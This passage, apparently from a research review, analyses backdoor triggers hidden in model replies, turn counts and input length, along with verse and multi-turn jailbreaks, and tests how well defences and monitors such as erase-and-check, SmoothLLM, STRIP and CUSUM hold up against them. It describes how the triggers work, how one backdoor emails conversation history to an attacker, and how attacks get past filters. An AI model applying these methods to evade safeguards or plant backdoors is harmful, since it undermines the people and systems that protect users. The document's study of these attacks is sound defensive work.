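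In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) moved the trigger from the user's messages to the model's own reply. The user first asks a harmless question that is likely to make the model use a particular word. In the main experiments this was "dormant", which can come up in answers about volcanoes, bank accounts or biology. Once the word is in the conversation history, the model complies with a forbidden request in the user's next message. The training examples came in matched pairs that differed mainly in whether the first reply contained "dormant", and the model complied only if it did.

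When the word appeared, the attack succeeded between 83.78% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of poisoned data. In the main test, however, the opening questions produced the word only 22% to 65% of the time. Together, these rates would give an overall success rate of about 31% for DeepSeek-R1 with the least poisoned data. But an attacker can choose the question, and five hand-picked ones produced the word in all 200 attempts on every model.

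This trigger isn't in the user's messages, so checking them can't find it. At least 84% of attacks still worked against the ONION defence, at least 82% against RAP, and at least 71% after machine translation of the text into German and back. Zhang and colleagues call this a blind spot in defences that concentrate on user input.

The trigger is still a single word, though, and the defender has the text that contains it. In an experiment close to a masking test, Zhang and colleagues replaced "dormant" in the model's earlier reply with a neutral word such as "serene" and left the harmful request unchanged. They measured how far the model's internal state pointed in a direction associated with refusing. This refusal signal was stronger with the neutral word in 95 of 100 pairs, and its average rose from 67.89 to 71.04.

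So changing one word in the history has a consistent effect. The experiment didn't compare this with the effect of changing other words in the reply, so it doesn't show that "dormant" would stand out in a search. Still, it suggests that a masking defence could find the trigger if it covered the model's replies as well as the user's messages. Running ONION on the replies probably wouldn't be enough, because the model uses the word naturally.

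The results for Gemma suggest the trigger may not always be a single word. With the least poisoned data, the model complied with about 17% of harmful requests even though the opening question had not produced "dormant". After an unrelated opening question, it complied with only 1%. Perhaps a related word such as "inactive" was sometimes enough, or the topic itself had some effect. In either case, deleting "dormant" might not always stop the attack.

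A trigger could also lie outside the current conversation. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a prototype that records trigger exposures across sessions and activates later. A defender who masks only the latest conversation could miss the earlier exposures. However, the prototype tracks them with an explicit module, so inspecting the software around the model might be more useful than masking text.

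### Counting the turns

*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of turns in the conversation as the trigger, rather than words in replies or user messages that a defender could mask. The attacker tampers with the code that computes the training loss but leaves the stored training data untouched. The resulting model behaves normally for eight replies and gives the attacker's reply from the ninth onward.

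The attack succeeded 98.10% of the time on average across four models, and they almost never gave the attacker's reply too early. It still succeeded between 95.47% and 99.82% of the time against ONION. Translating the text into another language and back was no better as a defense, since neither method changes the number of turns.

A chatbot can work out the turn number, which it isn't given explicitly, from the markers that chat software places around each message to separate the user from the assistant. To check that the model was responding to the turn number and not the conversation's length, Lu and colleagues varied the two separately. On the ninth turn, the attack worked about 97% to 99% of the time whether the input averaged 1,842 or 3,885 tokens. On the eighth turn, the model almost always behaved normally even with 3,842 tokens.

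If the model counts turns this reliably, deleting any earlier exchange should disarm the backdoor on the ninth turn, because the ninth becomes the eighth. All eight earlier exchanges would get the same score, so the test would not single out any of them. On the twelfth turn, deleting one exchange would not disarm the backdoor, and the defender would have to delete four. This is a threshold trigger that depends on the number of exchanges, regardless of their content.

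Changing the markers is another option, but it didn't work well. Replacing the role labels with generic ones still left the attack's success rate between 86.18% and 99.95%, probably because the rest of the format also reveals the number of turns. Rewriting the whole format reduced the success rate to below 5%, but it also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 46%. A clean model's score fell about as much, so the new format itself caused the drop.

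### Input length as the trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) describes backdoors triggered only by the number of tokens in the input. The trigger can be a minimum length, a range of lengths or one exact length, and the text itself can be completely ordinary. The poisoned examples were coherent texts of the right length with the attacker's label. They had no filler or sudden cuts, which the model might have learned to recognize instead of the length.

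The main test was sorting news articles into four topics. All three kinds of trigger succeeded more than 96% of the time on each of four models, and 100% on Qwen-3 and Phi-4. A clean model gives the attacker's label about 25% of the time, because that label is one of the four topics. On Gemma-3-4B, an exact-length trigger lowered accuracy on articles without the trigger only from 91.68% to 91.01%. The attack also worked on Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. It worked on tests of reasoning and general knowledge too, although accuracy on MMLU fell by about 5.6 points.

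An ordinary conversation can activate this kind of backdoor just by getting longer. In one experiment, the model was meant to wait until the history was long enough, then produce an instruction to email the conversation to the attacker. The simulated user kept chatting. The instruction appeared in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78.1% of those above 700. In 75% of the trials above 700 tokens, the start of the email also matched the real history. That group had only 32 trials, and Wen and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. An application that asks for confirmation before sending emails would also limit the damage.

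A backdoor triggered by input length is the limiting case for the localization assumption. Suppose it responds to inputs of at least 90 tokens, and a prompt has 100. If the threshold is perfectly sharp, deleting any 11 tokens prevents the backdoor from activating. The trigger can therefore be removed, but it isn't concentrated in a few tokens, because every token contributes equally.

Masking and deletion both work against a trigger word like "cf", but they differ against a length trigger. Masking replaces a token with a blank symbol, which leaves the input about as long as before, so even masking every word might not turn the backdoor off. UniGuardian's masked copies would all have roughly the original length, and none would stand out for having lost the trigger. Deletion shortens the text, but a leave-one-out test removes only one word at a time, which will usually be too little to turn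 the backdoor off.

### What the model responds to

Length is a property of the whole input, so it isn't obvious how a model detects it. Wen and colleagues investigated this by changing the position numbers that the model attaches to tokens. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which make the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between their positions. If token *t* normally has position *t*, there are two simple ways to change the numbers:

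- Adding a constant *c* leaves distances unchanged, because (*i* + *c*) − (*j* + *c*) = *i* − *j*.
- Multiplying by a stride *k* stretches them, because *ki* − *kj* = *k*(*i* − *j*).

They tried both on texts of 30 to 60 tokens, with a backdoor that should respond only to 90 or more.

| Change to the positions | Attacker's label |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Add 40 or 80 | 24.2% |
| Multiply by 2 | 81.7% |
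| Multiply by 3 | 100% |

The 24.2% is the natural share of articles with that label. The arithmetic fits the other results quite well. In a normal 90-token text, the first and last tokens are 89 positions apart. With a stride of 3, even a 30-token text spans 87 positions. With a stride of 2, a 60-token text spans 118 positions but a 30-token text spans only 58, which may explain why some of the shorter texts didn't activate the backdoor.

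A second experiment added 50 dummy tokens to a 50-token text and set the model to ignore them. The attacker's label appeared 26.7% of the time with or without the padding, compared with 100% for a real 100-token text. The model therefore responds to the spread of positions among the tokens it attends to, rather than to the physical length of the input.

Wen and colleagues also compared attribution scores for the two kinds of backdoor, using Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method. In a model with an ordinary "cf" backdoor, most of the score fell on "cf". In the model with the length trigger, scores were higher around the point where the text crossed the threshold and in the words after it. The researchers treat this as a qualitative illustration, not proof of what causes the output.

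A defender could easily misread such a map and take the highlighted words for the trigger, especially since deleting them might stop the attack. But they are ordinary parts of a news article, and deleting the same number of tokens from the start of the article should work just as well. To tell whether the words or the length triggered the attack, a defender would have to replace the highlighted words without changing the length, which should have no effect, or delete some unsuspicious words for comparison.

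The threshold is also somewhat blurred, because the model does not sharply distinguish neighbouring positions. In a version of the attack designed to reveal the developer's hidden instructions at 64 tokens, the success rate was already 15% at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. Shortening an input to just below the nominal threshold may therefore not prevent the attack.

### How existing defences performed

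ONION lowered the success of the length-triggered attack from 100% to 90.5% at its most aggressive setting. It did this only by accident. ONION had no suspicious word to find, but it deleted about ten tokens from texts averaging 100, and some of the texts became too short. At gentler settings it deleted fewer tokens and had less effect:

| Average length after ONION | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 98.4 tokens | 98.9% |
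| 95.8 tokens | 95.8% |
| 89.9 tokens | 90.5% |

If the threshold was 90 tokens, as in the other defence tests, the average text was just below it, yet 90.5% of attacks survived, probably because of the blurred boundary. Deleting a tenth of the words from 200-token texts would presumably have no effect.

STRIP makes several altered copies of a text and treats unusually stable predictions across them as a warning sign. The version that Wen and colleagues used adds about 60 tokens of unrelated text to each copy, so the test itself can push a short input over the 90-token threshold. They measured the entropy of the model's first output token.

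| Original length | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 tokens | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 tokens | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 tokens | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 tokens | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 tokens | 0.79 | 0.01 |

For the shortest texts, the two models look alike. For the longest, the backdoored model gives the same answer almost every time, so STRIP detects it. But none of the original texts was long enough to trigger the backdoor until STRIP added more text. A low score here is good evidence that someone has tampered with the model, but if STRIP were used to filter individual inputs, it would flag harmless texts. If a backdoor responds only to a certain range of lengths or to one exact length, the added text could make a malicious input too long to trigger it, and STRIP could miss the attack.

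A version of STRIP that replaces words without changing the number of tokens might work better. Every altered copy of a 100-token attack would still have 100 tokens, so the attacker's answer should persist, while the answer to a clean input would vary. Copies of a 60-token text would stay below the threshold, and the model would behave normally. Wen and colleagues did not test this version.

They also tried BAIT, which scans a model for suspicious outputs instead of searching an input for the trigger. BAIT flagged neither the backdoored models nor the clean ones. On the backdoored models, it either stopped without a useful result or produced a string unrelated to the attack.

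### Testing for length

Wen and colleagues write that a defender who suspects a length trigger could detect it by preparing inputs with similar meanings but different lengths and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour. For the news classifier, this could mean taking articles with a known topic, shortening them or extending them with relevant text, and checking whether the predicted topic suddenly changes at a certain length.

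Such a test should find a minimum-length trigger fairly easily, because every text above the threshold activates it. An exact-length trigger would be harder to find. If the backdoor responded only to texts of 137 tokens, and perhaps weakly to those of 136 or 138, a defender who tested every tenth length could miss it. The test inputs must also be long enough. Tests on short prompts would miss a backdoor set to respond after 50,000 tokens, just as an audit that stopped after eight replies would miss the turn-counting backdoor.

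An attacker can make the search harder by requiring a word as well as a length. Wen and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only if the input began with "cf" and was long enough. Although the training data included normal answers to inputs that met only one condition, the model began to misbehave on inputs that had the word but were too short, apparently because a rare word is a much clearer signal than length. Adding more normal examples with lengths close to the threshold largely restricted the backdoor to inputs that met both conditions.

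A test that varied only the length would miss the combined trigger, unless the test inputs happened to begin with "cf". But the trigger also contains a word that a defender could find. Masking "cf" in an attacked input that is long enough should stop the attack, as it would with an ordinary rare-word backdoor.

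## Jailbreaks written in ordinary language or spread over a conversation

Backdoors that respond to length or turn number only work if the attacker has tampered with the model. An ordinary user can also write an attack with nothing to remove, simply by asking in a different way. For the chatbot that must not give away the endings of detective novels, such a request could take several forms:

- Role-play: the user asks the chatbot to play a librarian writing a full catalogue entry. Deleting the librarian leaves a request for a catalogue entry, which looks harmless.
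- Persuasion: the user explains that a friend is losing her sight and can't finish the book. The defender can delete the reason, unless the user has worked it into the request itself.
- Verse: the user asks for a poem about the hand that stopped the colonel's clock. The word "murderer" never appears, so no deletion can bring it back.
- Mild questions: over several messages, the user asks who was in the house, whose alibi failed and who is missing from the last chapter. No single message asks for the murderer.

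These attacks break different parts of the localization assumption. A long story around a plain request breaks concentration, because the attack is no longer confined to a few tokens, but removal still works, because deleting the story exposes the request. Rewording the request also breaks removal, because the defender would have to restore the wording that was replaced.

Pratap and colleagues call a jailbreak "semantic" if it is fluent and has no compact group of tokens whose removal would neutralize it. By definition, then, a semantic jailbreak can't be localized to a few tokens. They did not mask words in their prompts to check that each prompt fit the definition, and some may not. UniGuardian, which does mask words, scored very well on human-written jailbreaks, though prompt length may partly explain this.

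### An audit of six defences

*Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues, tests whether defences built for machine-made suffixes also work against attacks written in ordinary language. It covers six defences and six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The researchers collected 100 single-message prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord and GitHub, and added some of their own. The audit contains 13,800 records, including multi-turn attacks and repeated runs at different settings.

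For each defence, they identified the condition it relies on and predicted the results if the prompts broke that condition. They report making these predictions before seeing the results. For erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on ever shorter versions of the prompt, they predicted that the jailbreaks would succeed equally often however much was erased. For SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over copies of the prompt with random character changes, they predicted that the jailbreaks would succeed at least as often as with no defence. They predicted that a perplexity filter would detect almost none of them.

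The table gives the share of the 100 prompts that succeeded. Semantic smoothing resembles self-denoised smoothing, but it rewrites the whole prompt instead of filling in masked words. The rewrites should preserve the prompt's meaning.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised smoothing | Semantic smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
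| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 10.66% | 16.00% | 11.53% |

On average, SmoothLLM slightly raised the attack success rate and erase-and-check had almost no effect on it. The rate under erase-and-check was 13.16% whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (about 40, 118 or 198 tokens). The perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

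The perplexity result is probably the most reliable of these, although its 3,000 records contain only 100 different prompts, each paired with six models and five thresholds. A perplexity filter has nothing to detect in fluent text, and its inventors had already acknowledged that it misses prompts written by people.

SmoothLLM works only against attacks that small random changes can break. Its changes do hit these prompts, but misspelling a few words in a story doesn't change what the story means, so the attack still works. Pratap and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the payload not being in a compact suffix, but SmoothLLM doesn't require the attack to be compact.

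### Four models that could only get worse

Four of the six models refused every prompt without any defence, so no defence could improve their results, and the six-model averages hide most of any benefit. For Phi-4 and Granite alone, mean attack success was 40% with no defence, 43.5% under SmoothLLM and 31.5% under erase-and-check. The fall of 8.5 points over 200 conversations could be chance, but it is much larger than the fall in the six-model average, from 13.33% to 13.16%.

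The same problem affects the audit's count of defences that backfire. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it, but seven of those involve models whose undefended rate was zero and could only rise. For Phi-4 and Granite, the success rate rose in four combinations and fell in six. The audit describes the 14-point rise for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM as the largest effect in the study, but self-denoised smoothing had a larger effect, cutting Granite's rate by 28 points.

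The prompts may explain some of the zeros. Developers may have trained their models to refuse well-known public jailbreaks, such as those posted on Reddit. The sample prompt that Pratap and colleagues print in full, a long survival story with a cast of experts, ends by asking only for a short answer if the model has understood. A model that complied would just say it had understood, and a judge should not count that as a jailbreak.

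The rise for Phi-4 from 24% to 38% is the audit's most striking result, because it suggests that a defence can do harm. A standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. But the audit compared five defences on each of the two vulnerable models, and if no defence had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this extreme about 28% of the time.

The attack success rate against DeepSeek also rose from 0% without erase-and-check to 11% with it, even though erase-and-check only blocks a prompt or lets it through and so cannot make a model less safe. If both runs had the same underlying rate, a gap that large would occur less than one time in a thousand. Something else must have changed between the runs, such as the generation settings or how the judge read the replies, which makes a 14-point rise harder to interpret.

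Even so, attacks on Phi-4 succeeded more often under all three defences that alter the text the model reads, and less often under both defences that leave the text alone. Pratap and colleagues suggest that noise disturbs the wording the model learned to refuse while leaving the meaning intact. *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM's character swaps also raised the success rate of an attack on Llama 2 that puts example conversations in the prompt, although random insertions lowered it. If Pratap and colleagues are right, more noise should make attacks on Phi-4 succeed even more often, but the audit tried only one noise level.

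Pratap and colleagues conclude from the flat erase-and-check result that no continuous stretch of the prompt carries the attack, but they erased text only from the end. A role-play frame usually comes first and the request last, so erasing from the end removes the request and keeps the frame. Testing whether the frame can be removed would require erasing from the beginning.

Their scoring of erase-and-check also seems inconsistent with the published method. In 283 of the 1,800 records, every shortened version of the prompt was labelled "unsafe", yet the audit counts 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. The rule that Kumar and colleagues published rejects a prompt after a single flag. If "unsafe" is the filter's verdict, the defence should have blocked all 91, and mean success would have been about 8% instead of 13%.

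### Tests in which erase-and-check worked

Other researchers have found erase-and-check very effective against fluent jailbreaks. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, compared older defences with their own, which disturbs token embeddings. These are the attack success rates for the older defences on Vicuna-13B, with a measure of ordinary usefulness in the last row:

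| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (nonsense suffix) | 80% | 3% | 4% | 17% |
| Random search (template and suffix) | 89% | 88% | 68% | 24% |
| I-FSJ (example conversations) | 95% | 92% | 55% | 21% |
| PAIR (fluent rewording) | 69% | 69% | 55% | 6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (combined strategies) | 75% | 75% | 52% | 37% |
| Accuracy on IFEval | 47.0% | 46.4% | 24.0% | 26.3% |

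Erase-and-check stopped 91% of the PAIR attacks that would have worked and about half of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks. But with the defense in place, the model lost 44% of its correct answers on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows harmless instructions, such as writing a letter entirely in lower case.

Much of the data in this table seems to date from 2024. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences, gives success rates on the same model for GCG, PAIR and random search, with no defence and with each of these three defences. Eleven of its 12 figures are identical to those in this table, and the exception is PAIR under erase-and-check, which it lists as 0%. The two sources therefore count as roughly one piece of evidence for these attacks.

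*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, adds results for other models. Erase-and-check cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 6% on Vicuna-7B and from 56% to 8% on GPT-3.5. For AutoDAN-Turbo on Vicuna-7B, the companion paper reports success rates of 37% under erase-and-check and 52% under SmoothLLM, exactly the same as the first paper reports for Vicuna-13B. Such a match between two different models is odd and makes these figures less certain.

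### Localization or a strict filter

These results don't show that erase-and-check found the harmful part of a PAIR prompt. In *JailbreakBench*, it used Llama Guard as the filter and could erase at most 20 tokens from the end of a prompt. If it worked by locating the harmful tokens, it should do best against GCG, which adds a nonsense suffix of about that length, and worse against fluent prompts with no suffix, such as PAIR's. But on Vicuna-13B, 17% of GCG attacks got through, compared with 6% or fewer of PAIR attacks.

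The benchmark also includes a popular role-play template written by a person. It worked 90% of the time on Vicuna with no defence, 73% under SmoothLLM and 1% under erase-and-check. Erasing 20 tokens from the end of a long role-play doesn't remove it, so the filter must have flagged the prompt with most of the attack still in place.

This is easier to understand from an example in the companion paper. The PAIR prompt casts the model as a security expert with a good reason to help, but then asks for the harmful program outright. A model under attack may accept the excuse, while a filter whose only job is to spot harmful requests can ignore it. (The example also ends by telling the model to begin its reply by agreeing, so erasing the end would remove one part of the attack. Localization may have helped a little.)

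We can get a rough idea of the filter's share from results for moderation models that read each prompt once, with nothing erased. Lin, Niu and colleagues tested two of them on prompts that had already succeeded against Vicuna:

| Method | PAIR attacks stopped | AutoDAN-Turbo attacks stopped | Effect on harmless IFEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, one reading | 74% | 49% | 4% wrongly flagged |
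| GuardReasoner, one reading | 99% | 76% | 24% wrongly flagged |
| Erase-and-check | 91% | 51% | 44% of correct answers lost |

Against AutoDAN-Turbo, running Llama Guard 3 once on the full prompt worked about as well as erase-and-check. Against PAIR, that single check accounted for most of erase-and-check's effect, and a stricter filter did better than erase-and-check. The comparison is imperfect because *JailbreakBench* used the first Llama Guard, and the 2026 paper may have used another filter. But it suggests that checking the prompt matters more than erasing parts of it.

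Repeated readings would also explain the damage to ordinary answers. At a 4% false alarm rate, 21 independent readings would reject 58% of harmless prompts, so a loss of 44% is about what one might expect if the errors partly overlap. But *JailbreakBench* found no large rise in refusals on its own 100 harmless requests, so the damage must depend on the filter or the kind of prompt.

Three runs with the same filter would settle whether localization helps. The first would check the full prompt once, the second would check 20 copies with words deleted at random, and the third would use normal erase-and-check. Localization would explain an improvement over the first run only if erase-and-check did clearly better than random deletion.

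This would also explain why the audit's results differ so much. Erase-and-check depends on a filter that recognizes the request. The prompts that Pratap and colleagues collected average nearly 400 tokens, and some, like the survival story, use a game instead of a direct request. A filter has less to recognize in such a prompt, no matter how many words the defence erases.

Attackers can also adapt to the filter. When Lin, Niu and colleagues ran attacks directly against a Vicuna model protected by erase-and-check, PAIR's success rate rose from 6% to 18% and AutoDAN-Turbo's rose from 37% to 50%. On Qwen2.5, PAIR's stayed at 6%.

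### Verse and the words that are missing

A poem may make a harmful request without using any harmful words. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 such poems and tested them on 25 models current in late 2025, reporting the results in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. Each poem was a short scene in metaphor that ended with an instruction. The poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, from 0% on GPT-5 nano to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is no matching result for the same 20 requests in prose, so the 62% doesn't show how much the verse contributed.

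Their larger experiment does have a comparison. They had a language model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard safety benchmark into verse, and tested both versions. Average success rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse, but the differences between developers were enormous:

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
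| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer in verse, with an unsafe response rate of 0.60% against 2.27% in prose. So "universal" in the paper's title is too strong, and training can evidently make a model resist such rewording. Smaller models often refused more than larger ones from the same developer. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to work out the request behind a metaphor.

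The scoring may exaggerate the danger. The judges could mark a reply as unsafe for engaging with a harmful request, even if the reply contained no usable detail. A vague poem may well get a vague answer that still counts as unsafe. But the same rule applied to prose and verse, so it probably can't explain the whole gap between them.

Members of the same team later tested which features of a poem make it work as a jailbreak. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) removed one poetic device at a time from prompts that had succeeded against Qwen3-14B, and added it to prose that the model had refused. This is a leave-one-out test on features of style instead of words. Each test used 30 pairs of prompts.

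No single poetic device was necessary or sufficient. Removing the rhyme turned only 5 of 30 jailbreaks into refusals. One poem still worked without several of its devices, and failed only when nearly all were gone. This looks similar to how a biblical style can act as a threshold trigger in a backdoored model.

Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into jailbreaks, but the rhyme was not the cause. The researchers had replaced openly harmful words with milder synonyms to make the lines rhyme. When they tested vocabulary separately, moving the harmful words from the prose into the poems consistently changed the model's behaviour, while swapping in moderately neutral words did not.

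A jailbreak written as a poem can succeed partly because it leaves out the words that would have made the model refuse. This is a more basic problem for masking than a payload spread over many words, because a defender can't restore missing words by deleting parts of the poem, whether singly or in groups. Restoring them takes a system that understands the poem well enough to restate its request in plain prose.

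Some of the effect may come from surrounding the request with more text. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts, and neither experiment included harmful prose padded to the same length.

### Several turns or several tries

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker usually starts with harmless background and builds on the model's own replies. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* reported that people using this approach succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-message attacks below 10%.

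The best recent measurements come from Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*. They ran five multi-turn attacks under common rules, then combined the best parts of two into a new one. With a fixed budget and one judge, the combined attack had these success rates on 159 harmful requests:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1% |
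| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% |

The two Claude models were the only ones of 21 on which an older attack did better, at 30.8% and 21.4%.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the judge. One attack on GPT-5 succeeded 81.1% of the time according to its own judge, but only 20.8% of the time when three judges had to agree. The number of attempts also matters. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn prompts, reports success rates above 88% with one judge and above 78% with another on every model tested, but it allowed ten attempts.

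Extra attempts may also explain part of the advantage that researchers credit to conversation. *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack, succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% within five. If five independent attempts each had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. A fair test would compare five turns of one conversation with five fresh single-turn conversations.

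Several other results suggest that later turns often add little. *PsychJail* (2026), an attack that learns to persuade, was allowed five turns, but its median success came on the first, partly because its training rewarded early success more. *ADVERSA* (2026) found that both successes against Claude Opus 4.6 and the only one against Gemini 3.1 Pro came in the first round, through an academic or network-testing excuse. One other conversation followed the expected pattern, in which the model firmly refused before a reframed request worked. The study ran only five conversations per model, too few for reliable percentages.

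*M2S* tested more directly how much the back-and-forth matters by combining whole multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts. These worked between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, in some cases up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations. For these attacks, the content mattered more than the back-and-forth. A defender who reads the conversation as one document should have access to everything the attack depends on, even if no single message looks harmful.

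### A monitor that mostly stayed silent

Pratap and colleagues also tested a defence meant for such attacks, a monitor that inspects the conversation after every message and can stop it. Of 6,000 four-turn attacks, 42.10% succeeded. The success rate was 75.7% against DeepSeek, which had refused all 100 single prompts, and 5.0% against OLMo. The monitor flagged only 12.11% of the successful attacks.

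The published monitor leaves open how to combine evidence from different turns, so the researchers chose a rule themselves. It is a classical method called CUSUM, which keeps a running total:

*G*(*i*) = max(0, *G*(*i* − 1) + ℓ(*i*)),

where ℓ(*i*) is positive if turn *i* looks more like an attack than like ordinary conversation, and negative if it looks less like one. The monitor raises an alarm when *G* reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and four mild questions score 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The total goes to 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and the alarm stays silent. One blunt question scoring 2.5 would set it off at once. The rule is the fastest possible in a certain worst-case sense, but only if the scores tend to be positive during an attack.

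The result therefore applies to this particular version of the monitor. The monitor's inventors reported a 93% defence success rate on their own benchmark. The audit also pools two ways of scoring, using a list of keywords for half of the conversations and a language model for the other half. Keywords would probably miss mild questions, so the language model may have done better than 12.11%. Pratap and colleagues call separate figures for the two methods the most important follow-up.

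The reported false alarm rate is doubtful too, because the "clean" conversations seem to be failed attacks rather than harmless conversations. The monitor flagged 15.1% of them, which would make it worse than useless if they were harmless. But it is not a mistake to flag a failed attack, and if an alarm ended the conversation, some of those attacks may have failed because of the monitor.

The audit has no multi-turn run without the monitor, so it doesn't show how many attacks the monitor prevented. Since a monitor can only stop conversations, the same attacks would presumably have succeeded at least 42.10% of the time without it. Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested their combined attack with and without a different monitor that also uses the conversation history. On Llama 3 70B, the attack succeeded 88.7% of the time without the monitor and 84.1% with it. On GPT-4o, the figures were 84.3% and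 81.1%.

These monitors look for harmful intent, but a defender could also test whether the model's answer depends on the earlier conversation. Chain of Attack, one of the attacks in *MT-JailBench*, runs a similar test after each turn. It compares the model's reply with the reply the model would give without the history, and moves on only if the history has brought the reply closer to the harmful goal. Deleting the whole history should therefore weaken attacks built this way. But a user who has spent an hour discussing a novel also expects the next answer to depend on that discussion, so a large effect from the history wouldn't by itself distinguish an attack from an ordinary conversation.

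## Defences that do not need to find a location

A defender who can't tell which words carry an attack can still disturb the whole prompt, correct the model's internal calculations, check the answer before releasing it, or restrict what the model is able to do. However, each of these defences relies on some other regularity in attacks, which an attacker can try to break.

### Adding noise until the model refuses

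Tools such as PAIR start with a request that the model refuses and reword it until one version works. Lin, Niu and colleagues infer that working jailbreaks are rare and surrounded by similar prompts that fail. A small change to a jailbreak should therefore make the model refuse it, while no small change to a harmless prompt should cause a refusal.

The detector adds noise to a token's embedding, trying one value after another, and labels the prompt a jailbreak if any value makes the model refuse. If none does within a fixed number of tries, the detector lets the prompt through.

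One experiment compared four targets for noise: the last token, the three words that a language model judged most harmful, words that set up a fictional scene, and random words. The last token worked best. The scene-setting words did slightly better than the harmful words, which did about as well as random ones.

If a jailbreak's influence came from its most harmful words, disturbing those words should work better than disturbing random ones. This test is imperfect because the most harmful words usually belong to the request rather than to the trick that makes the model comply. But disturbing the fictional words, which are closer to the trick, worked only slightly better.

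Stopping an attack by adding noise to the last token doesn't mean that the attack is located there either, since a prompt's last word may be "story" or "please". Noise there may work because the last token is next to the start of the reply, so changing it strongly affects the reply's first words. This is more likely than Lin, Niu and colleagues' suggestion that the final token summarizes everything before it, because the noise is added to the token's embedding, which the model looks up before combining the token with any others. The experiment is therefore evidence that the attack is fragile, since small changes in many places can stop it, but not that the attack comes from the places where those changes work.

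As the noise gets stronger, the model switches back and forth between refusing and complying, until very strong noise produces gibberish. About 90% of the successful values moved the embedding towards one of three particular tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the detector tries those directions first and then random strengths. The final version disturbs random tokens as well as the last token.

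| | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful PAIR prompts detected | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Successful AutoDAN-Turbo prompts detected | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| False alarms on two sets of harmless prompts | 1% and 0% | 1% and 2% | 0% and 0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo success, no defence | 75% | 31% | 60% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo success, defended | 26% | 10% | 29% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo success, adaptive | 33% | 17% | 30% |

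The perfect PAIR score on Llama 2 is weak evidence for the defence, because PAIR never succeeded against that model in the main test, even without a defence. In the adaptive tests, the attack tools targeted the defended model directly, and PAIR succeeded at most 4% of the time. This is encouraging, but the tools only kept rewording prompts until something worked. An attacker with access to the model's weights could search for prompts that still work under many noise values.

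The method also depends on noise producing a refusal, which may never happen if a poem hides its request so well that the model wouldn't recognize any similar version as harmful. It could also raise a false alarm when a nurse asks about overdoses, because the model may refuse similar versions of an honest question on a sensitive subject. The false-alarm tests used general instructions, which are easier to handle than sensitive questions.

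Harmless prompts take the most computation, because the search stops early only when it finds a refusal. Detection reached about 90% with 50 tries, so a harmless prompt might need 50 extra runs, although each run needs only the beginning of a reply. If the defender can't access a model's embeddings, they can find the noise on an open model and substitute the nearest real words. This caught 56% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts on GPT-4.1 and 76% on Gemini 2.5.

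### Damaging the prompt and repairing it

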